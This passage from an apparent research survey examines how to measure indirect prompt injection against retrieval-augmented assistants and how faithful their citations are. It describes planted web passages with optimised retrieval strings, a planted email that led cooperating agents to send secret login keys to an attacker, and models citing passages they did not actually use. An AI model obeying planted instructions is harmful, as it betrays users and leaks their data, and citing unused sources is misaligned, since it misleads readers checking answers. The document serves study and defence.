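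Chang and colleagues measured both rates. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, took 100 questions from each, and added one planted passage per question. With no text added to help it rank, the instruction never reached the top five, so the overall success rate was zero. They then attached a short string of words that a program had optimised for each question. In most of the collections, the retriever returned this version almost every time, and the overall success rate was often close to 1 on the 11 open-weight models in the study. Because the instruction to answer "Yes" was the same in both conditions, a test with hand-placed passages would have given a high rate for both and greatly overestimated the success of the plain instruction.

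The retrieval rate also depends on how well the genuine documents match the question, but not visibly on how many documents the collection holds. Chang and colleagues measured this competition by the similarity score of the fifth-ranked genuine document, which a planted passage has to beat to reach the top five. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, this score averaged about 0.82 on the questions where the planted passage failed to reach the top five, and 0.75 where it succeeded. A planted page about a little-known bridge would probably face weaker competition than one about a popular medicine.

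Models with extra training in following requests were generally more likely to follow the planted text. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones, although the largest had only 32 billion parameters. In a separate test with GPT-4o, now an old model, a user asked a group of cooperating agents to summarise emails on a common subject. A single planted email led the agents to copy secret login keys to an attacker in over 80% of trials.

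The product is exact only when both rates come from the same questions and the same system. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a filter placed between the retriever and the model. The filter scored each page for relevance, signs of search manipulation and instruction-like wording, and withheld pages above a threshold. In tests with 300 questions and four kinds of planted page, it cut the share of planted pages that reached the top ten from 94.1% to 15.8% with a keyword retriever. This is an 83% fall in exposure, but attack success may have fallen by more or less. The filter let some categories of instruction through about half the time and stopped most of the others, so the remaining pages weren't a random sample of the original ones, and models might obey them more or less often. The paper therefore reports exposure to planted pages separately from obedience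 to them.

### Instructions already on the web

Researchers wrote the planted texts in the experiments above. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues looked for instructions written by website owners and users. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. More candidates came from two services that scan internet servers directly. After discarding pages that only discuss prompt injection, such as tutorials and news stories, the researchers confirmed 15,387 instances, 12,075 of them in Common Crawl.

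The Common Crawl instances were on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in every million. This is a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses other languages, disguised wording and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. About 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content and about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, so many weren't attacks in the usual sense. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate a reputation, like the one on the Hotel Lorne's page. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which is a good marker for an experiment.

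About 70% of the instances were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends with the page. Whether these reach a model depends on how an assistant's software prepares pages. Software that keeps only a page's readable text will normally drop headers and comments, so the retriever may return the page without the instruction ever entering the context.

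Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the instructions. They chose 100 different instructions, each on a page where it had appeared, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The formats were plain text without markup, HTML, the raw response (HTML plus the server's headers), and a snapshot describing the page's structure as a browser renders it. This gave 5,200 runs, and they checked every output by hand.

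| Format | Instruction followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models complied most often, at 8.0% on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that markup helps a model detect that an instruction is hidden from human readers, while in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. Failed runs complicate this comparison, because HTML pages and raw responses were often too long for a model to process, and a model that produces no summary can't follow the instruction. Excluding the failed runs, which assumes they would have gone like the rest, raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%. Runs on snapshots seldom failed and had the same low rate, so length can't explain most of the difference from plain text.

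These compliance rates are far below those of Chang and colleagues, even though both studies included small open-weight models. Chang and colleagues planted a single text designed to force a one-word answer, while this study asked models to summarise pages containing whatever instructions people had put there. A compliance rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, instruction, task and page format tested. The 8% also doesn't account for retrieval, because the researchers gave the model the page directly. Summarising one page involves no competing passages either, unlike answering through a search assistant.

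Models from commercial providers pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs, and small open models did so in 4.8%. In six runs the model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. A reader who sees a warning therefore still has to check whether the rest of the answer follows the instruction.

### When an instruction backfires

A planted instruction can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't follow it. *The Injection Paradox*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested how planted instructions affect product recommendations. Without an injection, Claude Opus 4.6 placed the target brand among its top two recommendations 54% of the time. When one of the brand's four documents contained an added promotional instruction, the model didn't place the brand in the top two in any of 50 trials.

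A conventional attack success rate would be zero here, the same as for a model that ignored the instruction. But if the brand's chance of being recommended had still been 54%, the probability of 50 misses in a row would have been 0.46^50, which is effectively zero. The planted text therefore had a large effect on the answers, opposite to the one its author wanted. The brand's recommendations from the other three documents also fell, although those documents were unmodified. The effects went in the same direction for three brands.

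The same injection increased recommendations in the GPT models tested. The paper attributes the drop in Claude to safety training, which is plausible, since a model trained to reject injected text might also become less likely to recommend the brand that the text promotes. But Claude and GPT models differ in many other ways, so comparing one model before and after safety training would provide better evidence for this explanation.

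To catch effects like this, a researcher has to measure decreases as well as increases, instead of counting only the attacker's successes. The difference Δ, introduced earlier for whole passages, does this if it is applied to the instruction alone and keeps its sign. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the target brand, Δ = 0 − 0.54 = −0.54. The choice of outcome determines which changes the experiment can detect. Models almost never write "marmalade" in an answer about ferries, so the word's frequency can rise if a model obeys the instruction but can hardly fall. A brand that the model already recommends about half the time can be recommended more or less often. A thorough experiment would use a marker word to test for obedience and an ordinary outcome to test for side effects.

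An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the hotel page's instruction adds the Hotel Lorne to 15 of 100 answers and removes it from 15 others. Δ is zero, although 30 answers changed. Some of those would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt anyway, so the researcher should report gains and losses separately and compare both with the changes between two clean runs.

The effect in *The Injection Paradox* makes planted instructions harder for an outside observer to detect. If the Varnholt assistant had left out the Hotel Lorne, a visitor would have had no reason to suspect a planted instruction. The omission could mean that the assistant never retrieved the hotel's page, that it retrieved the page and ignored the instruction, or that the instruction counted against the hotel. The paper also raises the possibility that a company could plant instructions in a competitor's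 documents to make a model avoid that competitor. An observer could not then reliably tell who wrote an instruction from whom it appears to benefit.

Experiments can also measure accuracy. An injected passage may cause a wrong answer because the model follows the instruction, or because the passage has displaced the one with the right answer. Saxena's benchmark in *When Truth Is Retrieved but Ignored* rules out displacement by always keeping the correct evidence in the context, next to a realistic passage that contains an injected instruction. Some of the questions come from Natural Questions, the set of search queries also used in the poisoning experiments. Others are in the style of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

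If a model gives the attacker's answer in this design, a retrieval failure can't be the reason, because the evidence for the correct answer was available. Saxena measures the usefulness of the answers as well as attack success, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. It might give the correct opening year of a bridge but also obey an order to add a slogan. It might also disobey the order but give the wrong year, or decline to answer because the context looks suspicious. If all failed attacks were simply labeled "attack failed", a good answer and an unnecessary refusal would count as the same result.

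### No successes in 104 cases

When an experiment finds no effect, readers need to know how large an effect it could have missed. After testing their filter, Zhou and colleagues checked whether models would obey the planted pages. They chose 104 cases in which the planted page reached the top five, and asked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, whether the retrieved passages supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Each model received two versions of the prompt, one of which labelled the passages as untrusted. Even with the filter off, they confirmed no case in which either model obeyed a planted page under either prompt.

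If each trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^104 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/104) ≈ 0.028

If the true success rate were above 2.8%, the chance of seeing at least one success would have been more than 95%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives almost the same figure, 2.9%. Lower rates are still quite possible. If the true rate were 1%, an experiment of this size would produce no successes about 35% of the time, and a 1% rate would matter for an assistant that answers millions of questions.

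The bound near 3% holds only if all 104 cases were valid, independent trials without a defence, which is doubtful. Four cases remained unresolved for each model and prompt because their instructions asked for a letter-substitution cipher without specifying it fully enough to check. If all four were successes, the upper bound would rise to about 8.6%. Some cases also shared a question, and counting only the 90 distinct questions gives a bound of 3.3%. The same 104 cases were used with both models and both prompts, so treating the results as 416 independent trials would wrongly lower the bound to 0.7%.

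A valid trial also requires an instruction that the model is able to carry out. These models answered only 38% to 52% of the clean questions correctly, and some of the planted instructions asked them to encode text with a cipher. A model that attempts the cipher and gets it wrong has not resisted the instruction, although the scoring may count it as a failed attack. The researchers preliminarily labeled five cases as successful attacks, although the outputs didn't contain the cipher that the instruction called for. One remedy would be to test each instruction in the user's own request first, and drop the ones that the model can't carry out there.

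Zhou and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their two planned human reviewers were unavailable, and the researchers finalized their automated scoring rules only after seeing preliminary labels. The filter removed the planted instruction from 83 of the 104 contexts, but no attack was confirmed to have succeeded without the filter, so they conclude that they can't estimate any reduction in attack success. They also counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the planted task, so they would not have counted a planted page that merely changed "supports" to "contradicts".

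### Results in developers' system cards

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "defender success rate", the share of attacks that the model withstood. Against indirect injections, this rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. OpenAI also retired two older sets of injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

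Figures for earlier Claude models show how much a rate depends on the test. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, a security company, tests many developers' models.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
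|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface without safeguards, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface without safeguards, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
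| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Changing only the setting, from coding to operating a desktop, raised the success rate of planted instructions against Claude Opus 4.6 from zero in 200 attempts to 78.6%. Safeguards outside the model lowered the desktop rate to 57.1%. A developer that reports only coding results with safeguards on would therefore appear to have a much safer model than one that reports desktop results without them.

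The number of attempts matters just as much, and no simple formula converts the success rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another. At least one of 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, that figure would have been 99%. Attacks probably failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. If so, the result depends heavily on which scenarios the test includes.

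Even two tests with the same number of attempts may count successes differently. In its own browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks as it goes, 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of all attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, this was 1.4%. If there were ten environments with 100 attempts each, 14 successes in total would also give 1.4%, but the attacker would have broken into 10% of the environments if all 14 were in one, and every environment if they were spread over all ten. Gray Swan's figures after 10 or 100 attempts count whether any attempt succeeded, so they are naturally much higher than a percentage of individual attacks.

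The attackers differ too. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and measured its resistance with GPT-Red evaluations, so the 99.79% result may overstate how well Astra would resist an unfamiliar attacker. VentureBeat compared several developers' safety documents for earlier models and found that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.

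Rates are easier to compare when one organisation runs the same tests on every model, as Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker does for AI agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gaps this large probably reflect real differences between the models. But the rates don't measure how likely an assistant is to obey one particular web page, because the tests assume a determined attacker who can try repeatedly and whose text reaches the model.

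Attack success rates like these also count only the trials in which the model follows the planted instruction. In the brand experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 never made the recommendation that the instruction was meant to produce, so this kind of test would record 50 successful defences in 50 trials.

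## Citations as evidence of use

A citation doesn't reliably show where a sentence came from, though readers naturally treat it as if it does because it is the only part of a finished answer that identifies a particular passage. In the Varnholt example, the assistant cited the encyclopedia entry for a ferry that the entry doesn't mention and for a date that the model could have given without the entry.

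### How systems produce citations

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods. The model can write citation markers along with the text (generation-time citation), or the system can draft the answer first and add citations in a second pass (post-hoc citation).

The second pass may run a new search, so it can cite a document that the model never received. Wallat and colleagues call citations attached in this way unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model arrived at its answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes some post-hoc methods that instead trace a finished answer back to its sources through the model's attention patterns or other internal signals. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 18% of the methods that draw on outside documents search for evidence after writing, compared with 58% that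 retrieve documents first and then write from them.

Generation-time citations can also be unfaithful. A model usually puts the citation marker at the end of a sentence, so it has already written the sentence when it chooses which passage to cite. It can then pick whichever passage looks most similar to the sentence, even if it didn't use that passage to write it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) begins to trace the internal circuits behind this choice.

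Saxena and colleagues compared post-hoc and generation-time citation on four datasets and recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses. On one dataset, their most advanced post-hoc method cited 75% of the correct sources, while the generation-time method cited 37%. The difference matters to a reader who wants to check an answer, but these scores compare the citations with a list of correct sources, so they don't measure which passages the model used. A system could improve its score by adding citations in a second pass unrelated to how the model wrote the answer.

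### Support and influence

A natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text implies another, can be used to check whether a cited passage supports a sentence. This check can't establish that the passage influenced the sentence, which citation faithfulness also requires.

A passage can also influence a sentence without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" partly because of a document stating that Bonn is no longer Germany's capital. If the model cites that document, it is citing something it used, but the document doesn't name Berlin. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore scores three things separately: whether the answer is correct, whether the cited titles match the dataset's list of supporting documents, and whether removing a passage changes the answer or its citations.

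In another of their examples, a model already knows that Berlin is Germany's capital and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it. This would be post-rationalization by word matching. Researchers could test for it by copying a few words into a different passage and checking whether the citation moves there.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues built this experiment, known as the planting probe, on the principle that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. It has four steps:

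1. The model answers a question from retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer and add it to a document that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the phrase.

In one example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ran the model again. This time, it cited that passage as well as documents 1 and 2.

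*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* tested Command R+ on questions from Natural Questions. Cohere trained this model, which has 104 billion parameters, to write answers with citations. The published version of the study (2025) gives counts for three kinds of document.

| Document that received the phrase | Phrases planted | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document |
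|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 |
| Cited, but for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 |

The study's best-known claim is that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is 273 ÷ 476, from the second row. The researchers left out the 226 reruns in which the phrase did not reappear, because there were no citations for it to compare. The 273 cases are 39% of all 702 planted phrases.

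Both percentages come from reruns that each contained a document the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so neither is a share of ordinary citations. The 57% is also the highest of three rates for a single model, and the rate for unrelated documents was 12%. Later papers have applied the 57% more widely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for instance, presents it as the upper limit for citations in current RAG systems generally.

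Command R+ also cites three of its five documents on average, so it can add a citation without dropping another. In the *Rocky* example, it kept the original two citations. The citation to the Nixon passage is clearly bad, but it doesn't show that the model failed to use documents 1 and 2.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether the altered documents might have supplied the answer. For the 273 cases in the second row, they reran the model with only the altered document, and the phrase reappeared in 57 cases (21%). With only the documents the model had originally cited, it reappeared in 111 (41%). They had expected a rate near zero for the altered documents and a higher rate for the cited ones. In some of these runs, the model may have answered from memory or taken the planted phrase as a hint.

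### A control without the planted words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the probe on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They gave the model five passages per question and required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. A program then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence and copied them into another passage.

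When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

Their control measures how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words:

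Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The attributable rate (Attr) is the part of the citation rate that the planted words account for. In the main test, the words go into a retrieved passage that the model did not cite. Removing them restores the original context exactly, and the software always chose the model's most probable next word, so the model repeats its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage for the sentence, so the control rate is zero. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%), so Attr is 14.0 percentage points.

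A second variant shows why the control is necessary. The researchers insert the words into a passage that the model already cites for a different sentence, then check whether the new answer cites that passage anywhere.

| Dataset | Uncited passage: cited after planting | Attr | Passage cited elsewhere: cited after planting | Attr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | +14.0 | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | −15.9 |
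| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) | +9.1 | 97 of 123 (78.9%) | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 (14.8%) | +14.8 | 50 of 61 (82.0%) | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 (2.9%) | +2.9 | 558 of 623 (89.6%) | −10.4 |

The researchers had selected passages that the model already cited, so the control rate was 100% and planting could only lower it. The rates of 79% to 90% therefore don't show that post-rationalization is widespread. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, the attributable rate was positive again, at 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.

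The main test has the opposite problem, because its passages start with a citation rate of zero and any change in the model's citations can only raise it. In the second variant, adding four words caused 10% to 21% of the passages to lose a citation they already had, so a small edit can evidently shift citations even when the added words don't attract them. Some of the 52 citations on Natural Questions may have moved for the same reason. A stricter control would add four unrelated words to the same passage. Khan and Bhuyan did test passages from other questions without planted words, and the models cited only 17 of 7,625. But a passage about the right topic is more likely to be cited by chance.

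Khan and Bhuyan's main result is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found with the same kind of passage and questions from the same dataset. The two studies used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every sentence, whether or not the planted phrase reappeared. Their limit of one citation per sentence may also contribute to the gap, because a citation to an altered passage had to replace the original citation rather than appear beside it.

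The model followed the planted words about five times as often on Natural Questions as on RAGTruth, with the same instructions and scoring. RAGTruth uses ordinary web pages instead of Wikipedia, and its answers are longer, but the study can't show which difference matters. With a gap this large, testing on one dataset is not enough to characterise a model.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to find correct answers in documents makes it cite those documents more faithfully. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Each is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a reference and rewards a match. The table gives the attributable rate in the main test, in percentage points.

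| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, because the rewards depended on the answers, and for R-Search also on the search steps, but not on citations.

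The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, that is half the original rate, so training could have reduced the problem by a third without the study detecting it. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse.

The agents had also learned to run several searches, but in this test they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, and the study could score only the questions each model answered. The results therefore don't show how faithfully these agents cite when they do their own searching.

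### What a moved citation shows

Suppose the Varnholt assistant had correctly cited the harbour notice for its sentence about the ferry from Pier 6. The model had no other source for that detail, so the citation would be faithful. A researcher then adds "ferry from Pier 6" to the hotel's page and reruns the question, and the model now cites that page instead. The probe would record this as post-rationalization, although the model took the detail from the harbour notice in the original run.

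The probe can give this result because it tests how the model chooses a citation, which may be a separate process from how it finds the answer. If the model chooses citations by matching words, the citation can move whether the answer came from a passage or from memory. A moved citation is therefore good evidence of sensitivity to surface wording, but weak evidence that the original citation was unfaithful. A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model could answer "1931" from memory, then read the passages and cite the one that best supports the date.

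The planted words also change what the passage supports. A page with "ferry from Pier 6" added now gives some support to the sentence about the ferry. The plot summary in the Heath Ledger example was already about the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" brought it closer to the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this problem. Their prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, so citing one with the planted words could count as following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

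### Citations on answers from memory

A more direct test changes the fact instead of copying the wording. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers with both values or neither.

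Across the six models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of classified claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, 100% of claims from memory and 96% of claims from the passages had one. A claim from the passages was therefore 0.96 times as likely to have a citation as a claim from memory, so with this model the presence of a citation gives almost no evidence about whether a claim came from the passages.

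In 86% to 99.5% of cases where a claim did come from the passages, these four models cited a passage that contained the value. A citation may therefore be a reasonable guide to *which* passage a model used, if there is separate evidence that it used one. If several passages contain the same value, however, the model may have used a different one from the one it cited.

The edit itself can make a model rely on its memory, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the researchers changed dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they changed them by 120 to 200 years. A model might well use a passage with the right date but ignore the same passage after an edit moves a modern event to the 1800s.

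Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic support checks could identify the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, a check of the cited passage scored 0.532, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to a model answering from memory picking a citation that agrees with its answer, but none of the 35 claims from memory in these runs cited a passage containing the stated value. A good checker should have rejected those claims, so the checker seems to have been poor at noticing changed dates. In everyday use, the passage and the model's memory often agree, as they do about 1931, and then even a perfect checker would approve the citation.

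A similar gap appears in legal reasoning without retrieval. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) required seven models to name the legal authority behind a verdict, and the models named the correct one in at least two-thirds of their answers. But when the researchers asked about an unrelated authority instead, the verdict changed in only 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. An unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, because two authorities can lead to the same verdict. Most comparisons also used only 30 cases per model.

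### Labels that attract citations

Labels can also change which passages a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled each passage as written by a human or by a language model. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and an early version of GPT-4 on 500 questions from each of two datasets. For each question, only one retrieved passage contained the answer.

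In the clearest comparison, the passages stayed exactly the same and only the labels changed. In one condition, the passage with the answer had the "human" label and the others had the "LLM" label, and in the other condition the labels were reversed. Attribution bias is the difference in citation quality between the two:

bias = quality (answer passage labelled human) − quality (answer passage labelled LLM)

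One of their measures of quality is recall, here the share of questions for which the model cited the passage with the answer. The table gives the results for human-written passages from Natural Questions.

| Model | Cited the answer passage, labelled LLM | Cited the answer passage, labelled human | Correct answers, labelled LLM | Correct answers, labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
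| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 77.6% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 74.0% | 79.4% | 78.4% |

All three models cited the passage more often when it was labelled as human-written. The same was true when a language model had rewritten all the passages, so the models were responding to the label and not to the writing. The bias was between 3 and 15 points across both datasets and both measures of citation quality. These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. The doctoral thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) includes them as a chapter, but its later date doesn't mean that the experiment was repeated on newer models.

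Schuster and colleagues showed that source labels can change which of two conflicting answers a model favours. Here, the labels changed the citations much more than the share of correct answers. GPT-4 cited the passage containing the answer more often when that passage was labelled "human", yet gave slightly fewer correct answers. These averages may hide changes in some individual answers. Still, if a publisher's pages gain citations after it adds authors' names, it can't conclude that the pages now influence the answers more. The same caution applies to counts of the sites that commercial assistants cite.

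## Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

A researcher who can edit the context can test whether a model used a passage without relying on its citations. In an intervention test, the researcher logs a run, changes one passage, runs the same question again and compares the results. If "Pier 6" disappears from the Varnholt assistant's answer when the researcher removes the harbour notice, the model used the notice, even if it cited a different page.

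### Comparing two runs

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn. The score for passage i is the difference Δ introduced earlier, applied to the whole original answer y:

LOO(i) = P(y | q, C) − P(y | q, C without i)

A researcher who has access to the model's output probabilities doesn't need to generate new answers. Software gives the model the shortened context followed by the original answer, then multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in that answer.

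If a service returns only text, the researcher has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs, including repeats of the unchanged prompt. Suppose 17 of 20 answers mention Pier 6 with the notice in place, and 12 of 20 without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its standard error is about 14 points, so it could be due to chance. If the rates were the same over 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error would be about 6 points and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

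A count of changed answers should be compared with the same baseline. In Fasolino's system, 11.6% of answers differed between runs of the same prompt, so if removing a passage changed 15% of answers, only about 3 percentage points would exceed the baseline.

Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and moves the later passages up. Replacing it with an irrelevant passage keeps the number of passages the same, so a researcher can check whether the removal result came from the missing information or the shorter prompt. Adding a second copy tests whether repetition has an effect of its own.

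### CUE-R

CUE-R, which Jain and Vedam published in April 2026, makes all three changes. A keyword-based retriever selects five passages for each question. The model receives them with an instruction to answer only from them, and returns its answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, the identifiers of the passages it relied on, and a one-sentence reason. The software then picks a target passage and removes it, replaces it with one that doesn't support the answer, or duplicates it.

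To measure how much the trace changed, Jain and Vedam calculate a divergence:

D = 0.5 × J + 0.3 × A + 0.2 × |c − c′|

J measures how much the two lists of passages that the model reported using differ. It is the fraction of all the listed passages that appear on only one list. A is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and c and c′ are the two confidence figures.

One question asks for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. With the passage on Brown County, Kansas, the model correctly answered 9,984 with a confidence of 0.9. Without that passage, it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The two lists of passages had nothing in common, so J was 1:

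D = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

In the main tests, Qwen-3 8B answered 200 HotpotQA questions and GPT-5.2 answered 100.

| Condition | Qwen-3 8B, correct | Qwen-3 8B, mean D | GPT-5.2, correct | GPT-5.2, mean D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.585 | 0 | 0.690 | 0 |
| Target removed | 0.285 | 0.632 | 0.480 | 0.525 |
| Target replaced | 0.270 | 0.637 | 0.490 | 0.552 |
| Target duplicated | 0.585 | 0.074 | 0.670 | 0.077 |

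Removing one passage lowered Qwen's score by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 37.5. In a separate control, removing all the passages lowered it by 36 points. Replacing the passage lowered the score about as much as removing it, so the shorter prompt probably wasn't the cause. In a smaller test, Qwen scored 0.354 whether the replacement was random or similar to the original passage, which suggests that it failed mainly because the original was missing, not because the replacement misled it.

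These losses show the effect of removing a passage that was already likely to matter, rather than a typical retrieved passage, because Jain and Vedam didn't choose the targets at random. Their software selected a passage that the model had reported using and that the dataset marked as supporting the answer. If no passage met both conditions, it selected any passage the model had reported using. The results also can't show how accurate the model's reports are, since that would require removing unreported passages too.

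Removing a target passage that the model had listed increases the divergence D even if the answer and the confidence stay the same, because the model can't list a passage that is no longer there. If it originally listed only the target, J must be 1 and D at least 0.5. If it listed the target and one other passage, D is at least 0.25. Some of the average divergence of 0.632 would therefore remain even if no removal had changed the answer.

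Duplication avoids this problem because all the original passages remain available. Jain and Vedam take the divergence of 0.074 as evidence that a second copy changes how the model uses the passages, even when accuracy doesn't change. They set the randomness to zero, which should reduce accidental differences but may not remove all of them. The zero divergence for the original condition appears to come from comparing each run with itself, so it doesn't show how much runs of the same prompt normally differ. Running the original prompt a second time would have provided an estimate of that difference.

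Individual answers can also change while overall accuracy stays the same. In a check on 60 questions, Jain and Vedam put the second copy directly after the first. Accuracy stayed at 0.583, but four answers (6.7%) changed between correct and incorrect, so two must have become correct and two incorrect.

A second copy had a far larger effect in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, where two tables gave conflicting answers and the copy supported one of them. The HotpotQA tests weren't designed around such conflicts, so repeating a passage was less likely to change the outcome.

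Accuracy can also miss a model's use of passages when the model changes from one wrong answer to another. One question asked for the birth year of a manga illustrator, which was 1962. The model answered 1970 with the original passages and 1968 after a replacement. The accuracy score shows no effect, but the change in answer and the rise in the model's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 gave a divergence of 0.88.

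### When either passage is enough

Leave-one-out fails when the tourist-board page also mentions Pier 6. If the model gives the pier whenever it has at least one of the two pages, and never otherwise, removing just one page doesn't change the answer, so each page scores 1 − 1 = 0.

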